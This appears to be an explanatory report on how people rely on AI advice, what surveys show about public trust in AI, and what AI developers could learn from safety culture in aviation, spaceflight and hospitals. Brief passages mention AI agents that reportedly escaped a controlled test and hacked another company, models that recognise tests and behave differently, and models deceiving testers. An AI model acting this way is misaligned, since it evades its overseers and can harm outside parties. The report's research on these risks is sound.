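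People's ratings of an adviser can also differ from how they act on its advice. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who received no feedback rated how often the adviser was wrong on a scale of 1 to 7. They gave an average of 3.0 to the adviser that had always been right and 4.0 to the one that had always been wrong, yet they followed both equally in the last conversation. A company that relied on the questionnaire would conclude that its users were at least somewhat wary.

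Students also did not recognise why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those whose adviser was always wrong rated honest error (5.7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely explanations, although the second was true.

These experiments probably overstate everyday reliance in some respects, because the questions were hard, the students had little at stake, and few commercial chatbots have instructions to argue for false answers. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect even when participants had an incentive to be accurate, and the experiments with doctors involve people who know the subject.

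### What happens with doctors

NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. The group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so neither medical training nor the course was enough to protect them.

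Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the group without it. If the doctors had known when to defer to the model, they should have been able to get most of that gain. However, written cases overstate how well a model would do with real patients, because the relevant facts have already been selected.

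In a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's support. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The paper presents this as evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but similar notes could also mean that doctors ignored good advice, and the comparison doesn't measure how often they accepted bad advice.

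### Attempts to correct reliance

The easiest remedy is to warn users that the system can be wrong, but this seems to do little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested such warnings in a randomised trial and give the result in their title, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. Jones and colleagues had also told their students that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. A general warning doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt, because it applies equally to the good ones.

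A model's stated uncertainty can help people decide which answers to trust because it can vary from one answer to the next. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier studies in which stated uncertainty reduced over-reliance and made people deliberate more. This depends on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Jacovi and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that is right only half the time, which becomes useful if people can tell which half.

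Explanations have a weaker record than one might expect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. The system made separate assessments of each car from its photographs and its specifications, then combined them. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the separate assessments, and half of each group received written explanations.

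Explanations improved people's decisions, but mainly because people accepted more advice, whether it was right or wrong. They became no better at telling the two apart. If an adviser is right three times in four, someone who accepts everything will be right 75% of the time without using any judgement, so higher accuracy can hide greater over-reliance. People also accepted more advice when they saw that the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had designed the study so that agreement carried no information about whether the advice was right. Seeing the assessments disagree had no effect. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict.

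Friction means making advice harder to accept without thought. Designers might delay the advice, or require people to commit to an answer before seeing it. Mishra and colleagues note that such measures reduced over-reliance in earlier research but required more effort from users, which is a problem for a product that people use to save effort. Answering first also does not always prevent over-reliance, which still occurred in experiments by Jones and colleagues where every student had done so. Lee and See report that a different kind of friction helped in aviation research. When an automated system in a simulated flight handed its monitoring task back to the person for ten minutes, people were substantially better at spotting its failures afterwards.

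Making answers easier to check is the best-supported remedy for misplaced trust. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A link to the passage that supports a claim about a drug dose lets the reader check the claim, which a fluent explanation alone does not. But some questions, such as which career or investment to choose, have no quick check, and a user may never know whether the advice was to blame for a bad result.

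### How much trust to aim for

People who design AI systems disagree about whether users should trust those systems more. Jacovi and colleagues observe that much of the literature on explainable AI treats increasing users' trust as a main purpose. Companies also have a commercial reason to increase trust. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that firms may be dropping medical disclaimers from their chatbots to win trust as they compete for users. O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, quotes him as saying that removing the disclaimers makes people less worried about false medical advice and increases usage.

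There is a reasonable case for raising trust in a system that works well. When a doctor rejects its correct advice, patients can be harmed, and that harm matters as much as harm from over-reliance. Distrust can also sustain itself, because people learn little about a system they refuse to use. On this view, users need some encouragement at first, before they have any experience to help them judge how far to trust the system.

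Lee and See disagree, advising designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Most ways of encouraging trust work equally well for a bad system. A friendlier tone or a persuasive explanation makes people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, and the company gains from the extra use either way. There is also little sign that ordinary chatbot users need encouragement. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and other people's 65%.

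Calibration has its own weakness as an aim, because it is hard for users to achieve. The students without feedback had four chances to notice that their adviser was always wrong, but this made no difference to what they did. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better, if people can understand it well enough to know when to rely on it. Few AI companies are likely to offer a less capable model for that reason.

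Raising trust and calibrating it conflict less where people have been shown to rely on a system too little, as may be true of doctors with a good diagnostic model. Publishing the model's error rate on similar cases could then do both. For a member of the public asking a chatbot about a drug dose, the evidence supports the more cautious aim of calibrating trust. They probably trust the chatbot enough already, and they are unlikely to find out in time if they trust it too much.

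## What surveys show about public trust as use spreads

In one of the largest surveys on trust in AI, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% intentionally used AI regularly, while only 46% were willing to trust it.

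Being willing to trust AI meant, for example, relying on its output or giving it the information it needs to work, which is close to the definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. In all 47 countries, people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effect on society.

### Does trust fall as use rises?

People in 17 countries have become less trusting of AI and more worried about it as adoption has increased, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The announcement compares the new results with the team's previous study, which it ran before the release of ChatGPT, but doesn't give the size of either change. *Trust in artificial intelligence*, by Akbari, Mabbott and colleagues, describes the previous study as a survey of over 17,000 people in those countries, most of which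 are rich.

The polling company Ipsos has asked about AI every year since 2022, and its results look different. Its 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, charts the average share of people who agreed with each statement:

| Statement | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
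|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| I trust AI not to discriminate | – | 56% | 54% | 55% |
| I trust companies that use AI to protect my data | – | 50% | 47% | 48% |

The two measures of trust have barely moved since 2023, but both start after ChatGPT came out, while the Melbourne team's baseline is from before its release. Nervousness jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. If trust fell in the same period, both surveys could be right, and the fall would look more like a single reaction to the arrival of chatbots than a steady effect of using them.

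The surveys also differ in their questions and countries. Someone can be willing to rely on a chatbot's answers and still doubt that the company will protect her data, so the Melbourne and Ipsos figures need not move together. Ipsos has changed which countries it surveys over the years, which can shift the average even if nobody changes their mind. The Melbourne comparison uses the same 17 countries throughout, but excludes four of the six emerging economies where attitudes to AI are most consistently favourable.

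The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) provides a cleaner test because it covers one country and used identical wording both times. American adults were asked in April 2025 and again in March 2026 how much of the time they could trust information generated by AI. The share answering "most" or "almost all" of the time barely changed, from 22% to 21%, while the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%.

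Opinion of AI did get worse in other respects. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Part of that rise probably came from people making up their minds, since the share with no answer fell from 18% to 11%. But the share expecting more good than harm also fell, from 38% to 34%. Evidently, people can come to expect more harm from AI without changing their view of how often it is right.

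At any one time, the people who use AI most also trust it most. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, an American research organisation, includes a November 2025 survey of 1,090 adults. Of those who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% said they had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other.

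If using AI made people trust it, trust should have risen as use spread, and NORC's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Between April and November 2025, daily users rose from 14% to 21% of adults, and people who never used AI fell from 51% to 38%. If each group had trusted AI as much in April as it did in November, the change in the mix of users alone would have raised overall trust from about 43% to about 51%. NORC asked about trust only once, so it can't confirm such a rise, and Quinnipiac found none over a similar period. Later users may remain warier than early enthusiasts. Or trust may have fallen within each group by just enough to cancel the effect, though that would be more of a coincidence. To tell which explanation is right, a survey would have to return to the same people.

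### Trust in the answers, the companies and the government

How much trust a survey finds depends heavily on what it asks. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount, and 58% trusted it not much or not at all. Several weeks later, YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens about particular tasks. These are four results from one country within five months:

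| Survey | What people were asked to trust | Share trusting |
|---|---|---|
| NORC, November 2025 | Information from AI, "some" or "a lot" | 50% |
| YouGov, February 2026 | AI in general, at least "a fair amount" | 35% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI to make ethical decisions, at least "a fair amount" | 23% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Information from AI, at least "most" of the time | 21% |

NORC and Quinnipiac both asked about trust in information from AI, but NORC found more than twice as much trust. Of NORC's respondents, 45% had some trust and only 5% had a lot. "Some trust" is an easy answer for a person who finds a chatbot useful but often wrong. Headlines saying that half of Americans trust AI and that four in five don't could therefore both be accurate.

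Trust in AI companies is harder to measure because few survey questions ask about AI developers specifically. The 48% in the Ipsos survey trusted companies that use AI, which could include a bank or a supermarket, and only to protect personal data. Quinnipiac came closer by asking Americans whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Only 5% thought they did, the same as a year earlier. The share who thought they did not rose from 37% to 47%, while fewer said they didn't know enough to judge. This question is about goodwill, so a user could answer no and still trust an AI product to correct her grammar.

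People in many countries trust governments more, though not in the United States. Stanford HAI reports that, on average, 54% of people in the 2025 Ipsos survey trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, with Singapore highest at 81% and the United States lowest at 31%. The Pew Research Center asked a similar question that spring, about regulating AI "effectively", and 44% of Americans said they trusted their government to do it. Across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

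American confidence in federal regulation of AI was low before the latest models appeared. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Fox News polls in which 39% of voters were confident in 2023 and 36% in January 2026. RealClearPolling presents this as growing doubt, but Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* calls the view largely consistent, which is a fairer description of a three-point drop in three years.

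Trusting a government to regulate AI is different from trusting it to use AI. In 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked people in its member countries how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six good outcomes with AI (OECD, 2026). More people expected better-tailored services (43%) and lower costs (42%) than fair treatment (35%), transparency (34%) or protection of personal data (32%). Similarly, the Melbourne respondents thought AI was capable but doubted its safety.

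In the OECD's survey, 35% of people were confident of none of the six outcomes, meaning they gave none of them a score of 6 or more out of 10. The OECD calls this group "very sceptical", which is too strong for some of them, because the group includes anyone who gave every outcome a neutral 5 or answered "don't know" throughout. For each outcome, up to a quarter of people gave one of those answers. The OECD takes this as a sign that many people know too little about government AI to judge it.

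### Emerging and advanced economies

People in emerging economies report using AI more and trusting it more. In the Melbourne study, 80% of them used it regularly and 57% were willing to trust it, compared with 58% and 39% in advanced economies. More of them had some training in AI (50% against 32%), and more reported benefits from AI (82% against 65%). Attitudes were most consistently favourable in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

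Gillespie thinks people in emerging economies probably trust AI more because it offers them more, relative to what they have, and plays a growing part in economic development. A chatbot that gives tolerable medical or legal advice is worth more to someone who has no doctor or lawyer nearby. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) likewise links excitement about AI to a country's economic outlook. People in emerging economies also have more confidence in the industry and in existing safeguards, so some of their trust in AI may be trust in the institutions around it.

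But part of the gap may reflect who answered. Stanford HAI notes that the Melbourne survey was online and its Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated. The differences between countries remain after the researchers control for age and education, but these controls can't account for the views of people who never go online. Stanford HAI also notes that, contrary to the survey's pattern, AI adoption across whole populations rises with national income. The Pew Research Center found that only 14% of people in India had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half in the United States, Germany, France and Japan. The 80% figure for regular use therefore probably describes city-dwellers with internet access better than whole populations.

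Some people may be more inclined to agree with any statement in a survey, and if that habit is more common in some countries, it would inflate measured trust there. It can't be the whole explanation, because China and Indonesia had the highest shares of people excited about AI in the 2025 Ipsos survey, yet fewer than half of respondents there agreed that AI made them nervous.

National wealth also predicts trust in AI less well than the averages suggest. Gillespie and colleagues found comparatively high trust in Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Israel and Latvia, all advanced economies. But people can apparently trust AI and still doubt their government's use of it. Norway and Latvia are also among the countries where the OECD found that over 40% of people expected none of its six good outcomes from government use.

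### Polls after the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, which ended on 20 September, found 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since pollsters first asked the question in March, and only 11% thought its impact was positive.

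The figure was already 36% in August, so the rise to a record is less dramatic than it sounds. Two random samples of this size can differ by nearly four points by chance. The August poll may also have caught some of the reaction to the hack, so comparing it with September doesn't isolate the hack's effect.

Polls on the pace of AI show no obvious jump either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reported on 8 October that 64% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. That is lower than the 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll reported in May, before the incident, in *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026). Differences in pollster and wording can easily produce a seven-point gap, so this isn't evidence that people relaxed. The May poll does suggest that most Americans already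 held this view before the summer. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing.

These polls asked about companies, society and the speed of development, so they can't show whether someone alarmed by the hack still trusted a chatbot's recipes as much as before.

### Using what one distrusts

In the Melbourne survey, 66% of respondents used AI and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it without being willing to trust it. NORC's figures allow a closer estimate for the United States. About a third of Americans who used AI in their personal lives had little or no trust in its information. Most of these were occasional users, and only one in five daily users had so little trust.

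People can have sensible reasons to use a tool they don't trust. A person who asks for a birthday poem loses nothing if it is bad, and a programmer can run the code to check it. Others may feel they have no choice. Half the employees in the Melbourne study worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI. A survey that measures only use and trust can't distinguish these reasons, because it doesn't record what people used AI for or how much a mistake would have mattered to them.

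A survey also cannot show whether respondents' trust is deserved. A single figure of 46% for "AI" covers tasks that warrant very different amounts of trust. Level trust is just as hard to interpret when the systems are changing. If chatbots became more accurate between Quinnipiac's two polls, Americans may have trusted them too much at the time of the first or too little by the second.

Behavior at work suggests that stated distrust of AI offers limited protection against its errors. In the Melbourne study, 66% said they relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students likewise followed a bad adviser even though they rated it as less reliable.

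## How safety culture works in hazardous industries

People who use an AI company's products depend on its staff to find faults and act on them. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have depended on their staff in the same way for decades, and researchers have studied what happens when this fails. Before many disasters, people in the organisation knew of the hazard but nobody acted on it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, calls it a misconception that such catastrophes are freak accidents. Safety culture therefore depends largely on how an organisation responds to warnings.

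### How a warning leads to a change

Suppose brake pads from a new supplier are wearing out early at a garage. An apprentice has to notice the wear, think it worth mentioning and dare to mention it, and the owner has to listen and then stop fitting the pads. If each of these five steps succeeds four times in five, independently of the others, the problem gets fixed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). Making one step perfect raises that to 41%. In practice the steps affect each other, because an apprentice who has seen the owner ignore other warnings may stop mentioning his own.

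Some organisations seem to manage all five steps well. Researchers who studied how nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids avoid accidents called them high-reliability organisations. The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, with a colleague, summarised the findings as five habits, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes for AI researchers:

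| Habit | What people do |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study every known failure and near miss, and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in people with different training, who may explain the same event differently |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group constantly checking whether known causes explain what the system is doing |
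| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising together when something unexpected happens |
| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most decide, and let anyone halt work |

Problems are harder to notice when knowledge is scattered. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, where no one knew the full state of maintenance. Maintenance workers often see the early signs of trouble, but companies focused on new features may pay little attention to them.

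People may also notice a problem but decide it isn't worth raising. Most pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, are much less accurate on darker skin. Earlier studies had judged the error acceptable, and the US regulator issued a formal alert only in 2021. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that frequent alarms can also dull people's response to them. Rewards can encourage people to raise problems. In interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), practitioners mentioned bonuses for employees who had described a hazard before it came to light.

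Whether people speak up about problems depends largely on how they expect to be treated. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard management scholar, popularised the term "psychological safety" for a climate in which people can raise concerns and admit mistakes without fear of punishment or humiliation. Blame-free reporting serves the same purpose by using error reports to improve the system rather than to discipline whoever made the error. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) repeats the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that operators' errors are products of their working environment. If a nurse confuses two drugs with similar labels, dismissing her does not change the labels. Blame-free reporting may also protect careless people, so many organisations protect honest mistakes but still punish recklessness.

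A warning then has to reach somebody with authority who will take it seriously. The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they handle information. In a "pathological" organisation, managers punish people who bring bad news. In a "bureaucratic" organisation, managers ignore them, perhaps because the problem belongs to another department. A "generative" organisation trains people to bring bad news and investigates what they report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a longer scale that also includes "reactive" and "proactive" stages, and recommends that auditors check whether an AI company looks for hidden faults before they cause incidents.

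Managers can also hear a warning and explain it away. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank that showed rising interest rates would endanger its bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. Appointing an official critic may not help much, since experiments have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues see the dissent as a formality.

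Finally, the work has to stop or change when someone raises a concern. A junior pilot can overrule a senior one only if the airline will accept a delayed or cancelled flight. Kroll and colleagues think the important question is whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. If it hasn't, staff have to argue each case from scratch, usually when stopping is most expensive.

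### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated at a televised hearing how low temperatures would make such a ring fail.

Some engineers at NASA and its contractors had known about the problem for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how they came to accept it. The design allowed for no damage to the rings, but engineers found that gas had eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded that the joint had enough margin to tolerate the damage, and cleared the shuttle to fly again. When later flights came back with damage, engineers compared it with what they had already accepted,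 and gradually stopped applying the original standard.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from the rules come to seem acceptable because no harm followed earlier ones. It didn't require recklessness. In her account, people at NASA mostly followed its procedures and formally reviewed each decision to accept more damage. The successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster can rule out only a failure rate above about 12%, and that assumes the next launch will be like the earlier ones.

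*Challenger*'s last launch was colder than any shuttle launch before it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching with the booster seals below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any previous flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

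The engineers' warning had got through four of the five steps. They noticed the danger, thought it worth raising, dared to raise it and were heard by people with the authority to stop the launch. But their data were inconclusive, since a warm flight had also come back with damage. They had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when a cautious organisation would have wanted proof that it was safe. For the same reason, Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to bear the burden of proving safety.

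*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* blames a launch culture in which keeping up the pace came to matter more than safety. Vaughan accepts that schedule pressure mattered but puts more weight on the gradual acceptance of ring damage over the years. The two explanations suggest different remedies. A looser schedule would have made it easier to wait for a warmer day, but it wouldn't have restored the rule that the rings should come back undamaged.

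### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was known for putting engineering first. Critics often date its decline to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. They say its leaders cared more about costs and the share price after that. In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to update its 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically.

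Kroll and colleagues say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities around this software. Boeing argued to regulators that the software's successful use in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. For example, it relied on one sensor, while the tanker's version compared two. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

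Boeing still had safety staff, procedures and a regulator, so a decline in culture may not be visible from outside. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX to argue that an organisation can complete all its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. It also argues that AI developers face the same pressures. These cases can help explain how organisations fail, but all three ended in disaster, so they can't show how many other organisations faced similar pressures without an accident.

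### Why a good culture can report more errors

Comparing many workplaces would help, but researchers then need a reliable count of errors, and a workplace's culture affects how many errors people report. Edmondson discovered this as a doctoral student studying errors in giving drugs to patients at two hospitals (Edmondson, 1996, *Learning from Mistakes is Easier Said Than Done*). She expected better teams to make fewer mistakes, but they reported more, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges. She suspected that they were more willing to talk about mistakes, and further investigation found that the best teams did have a more open climate.

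The eight hospital units Edmondson studied varied widely in management style, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. One nurse in a punitive unit recalled feeling "like a two-year-old who had been bad" after making a mistake. In the open units, nurse managers discussed their own mistakes with staff. Wards in the same hospital differed in this way, so a good average for a whole organisation can hide a team that keeps quiet about its mistakes.

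Suppose one ward makes 100 errors and reports 20, while another makes 60 and reports 45. The second ward is safer but appears more than twice as dangerous. If the hospital gave bonuses for low report counts, it would reward the first ward and teach the second to report less. Eight units is a small sample, but the same problem arises wherever managers count reports. When reports rise, managers can't tell from the count alone whether safety is getting worse or people have become more honest. Deaths and serious injuries are harder to hide, but they are rarer.

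### Does a good safety climate predict fewer accidents?

Researchers have compared safety climate, as measured by staff surveys, with accidents in many workplaces. They usually report a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that workplaces with a better climate tend to have fewer accidents, and one near zero means that the two are barely related. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) and *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) are meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies.

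| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | One person's view of the climate and accidents | 27 | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | A group's shared view and accidents | 13 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's climate and its later injuries | 11 | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's injuries and its later climate | 10 | −0.29 |

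Squaring the correlations shows that individual views of the safety climate account for about 2% of the variation in accidents, and shared views for about 15%. The group figure may be higher partly because injuries are rare. Whether one person gets hurt in a given year is mostly luck, which averages out somewhat across a group.

A correlation of −0.39 is moderate, but it doesn't show that a better climate prevents accidents. In many of the studies, researchers asked about the climate after the injuries had happened. People who have seen a colleague get hurt may reasonably conclude that their employer neglects safety, so the injuries may have shaped the survey answers. Beus and colleagues separated the link from climate to later injuries from the link in the other direction and found them about equally strong. An earlier meta-analysis found the link from climate to later injuries to be stronger,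 so it is unclear which direction matters more.

Dangerous work can also produce a misleading correlation. Some climate surveys include questions about how risky the job is, and an oil driller will report more risk than an office worker, however well the company runs the rig. Beus and colleagues found that surveys with more such irrelevant questions had a stronger link with past injuries. Under-reporting may hide a real link if workplaces with a bad climate record a smaller share of their injuries. Beus and colleagues cite an official audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of American workplace injuries go unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus.

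The link also varies a great deal between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimate that the correlation between climate and later injuries could range from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the setting. It also weakened when researchers counted injuries over longer periods, so a good survey result soon goes out of date. The most dependable predictor was whether staff believed that managers were committed to safety, with a correlation of −0.30.

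Safety climate predicts safety outcomes, but researchers have not firmly established what produces a good climate, according to *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019). Most of the evidence on safety climate concerns injuries to staff, including slips and trips. It gives some reason to expect that a good climate helps prevent disasters, but disasters are too rare for the same studies to test this directly.

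### What AI developers could borrow

In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, Manheim (2023) argues that other safeguards depend on culture. Audits and standards can help people who care about safety to act on that concern, but if people don't care, most safety measures turn into box-ticking and companies find ways round the rules, as carmakers did when they cheated on emissions tests. Interviews for the 2022 study of hazard analysis offer some support for this. One consultant complained that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to placate newer employees.

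Safety procedures borrowed from hazardous industries may do little where the safety culture is weak. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applied a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering to AI products, suggests that the method could help build a safety culture. But it acknowledges that a company will give staff the time and money to use the method only if it already values safety.

Dietterich is more concerned with the organisations that use AI, and argues that they shouldn't use it where the people around it can't work reliably. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events to find 234 people with outstanding warrants, but another 2,451 alerts, 91% of the total, were false. Officers who can check each alert calmly might cope with that many false alerts, but an officer wearing a body camera and facing someone who may be armed could not. Dietterich also wants AI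 systems to monitor the people they work with for overconfidence and complacency, and to be able to halt operations. This could help if the system is trustworthy, but it would be a poor safeguard against a fault in the system.

Kroll and colleagues support many of the practices of high-reliability organisations, but they warn against treating culture as something a company can install. A culture grows out of an organisation's history and how power is distributed within it. Culture can make raising a concern acceptable, but incentives and authority determine whether anyone acts on it. A new reporting form or safety course may therefore change little if managers still earn promotion by releasing products quickly.

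They also warn that safety is a property of the whole system in which people use a model. A chatbot may pass its tests and still contribute to a patient's death if a hospital expects an overworked nurse to catch its mistakes. The hospital may then blame the nurse, although she had little chance of catching the error. On this view, a model's safety score is useful but describes only one component of the system.

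Site reliability engineering is one encouraging precedent from the software industry. Managers decide in advance how much downtime an online service may have, which they call its error budget. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the service exceeds its budget, the team can delay new features without having to argue the case from scratch. Managers can still overrule the team, but the practice deliberately makes that difficult. Kroll and colleagues think it works mainly because its advocates got company leaders to commit in advance to a long-term reputation for reliability, despite short-term pressure to release products. They argue that when safety also goes against a company's long-term interests, the commitment has to come from outside forces such as regulation.

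Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI is so new it needs a separate science of safety, and object to treating it as a potential disaster in itself. They are right that a company with a new technology still faces old problems such as haste and fear of bad news. But some AI models, unlike brake pads, can recognise a test and may behave differently because of it. This kind of hazard requires research on the model itself as well as on the organisation around it.

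### Where the analogy is weak

Airlines and nuclear operators have long accident records, settled procedures and equipment that changes slowly. Pilots say that checklists are written in blood, because many of the items were added after an accident. AI companies have had little time to build up such a record, and a new model can make last year's procedures obsolete.

Manheim acknowledges several of these difficulties. People in AI disagree about the main risks, while a safety culture usually needs some agreement. Many of the risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others, so staff don't get the regular reminders that a miner or a surgeon gets. Checklists and drills suit familiar dangers better than unfamiliar ones. AI companies have also inherited habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that prize speed. Manheim contrasts them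 with airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals, where he says a safety problem stops everything. The contrast seems too generous to the older industries, given what Edmondson found in punitive hospital wards.

AI's short accident record only partly weakens the analogy with hazardous industries, because preoccupation with failure starts from the assumption that some dangers have not yet appeared in any record. An AI company doesn't need decades of accidents to learn from before it can study near misses, invite disagreement and let any employee halt a release. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) tries to turn such principles into specific rules for researchers, including documentation, adversarial testing and several layers of safety checks.

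The lack of settled standards is a more serious problem. NASA's engineers had a rule that the O-rings should come back undamaged, so investigators could later trace how the agency drifted from it. Nobody specifies a language model's behaviour in that detail. If a new model deceives its testers slightly more often than the last one, staff may have no agreed limit to compare it with. Companies can set limits before they see the results, but they have little evidence about which limits are safe.

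### Perrow's objection

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have catastrophic accidents however well they are managed. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and trouble spreads too fast for people to intervene. Several small faults, each harmless alone, can then combine into a disaster. Extra safety devices may make this worse because they add parts that can interact. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

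Research on high-reliability organisations was partly a reply to Perrow. It cited aircraft carriers and power plants that ran for years with remarkably few accidents. But a good record can't refute his argument, because he never claimed accidents would be frequent. His argument is also hard to test, since its supporters can always say an accident hasn't happened yet.

Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson in taking a middle position. They think added controls can make a system safer if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against that model. Redesigning the system so that the hazard can't arise is better still, and can reduce both risk and complexity.

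Perrow's objection applies to some uses of AI more than others. A person who asks a chatbot for advice usually has time to reconsider, and one bad answer doesn't necessarily lead to another. Thousands of agents that share a model, act within seconds and respond to each other's output are much closer to the systems he described. Leveson's approach is harder to apply to these agents, because engineers can't yet write an explicit model of how a language model will behave. They can still limit what an agent has access to, which can stop it from emptying a bank account, for example, even if the model is faulty and everyone at the company missed the warning signs.

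## Safety culture at AI companies since 2024

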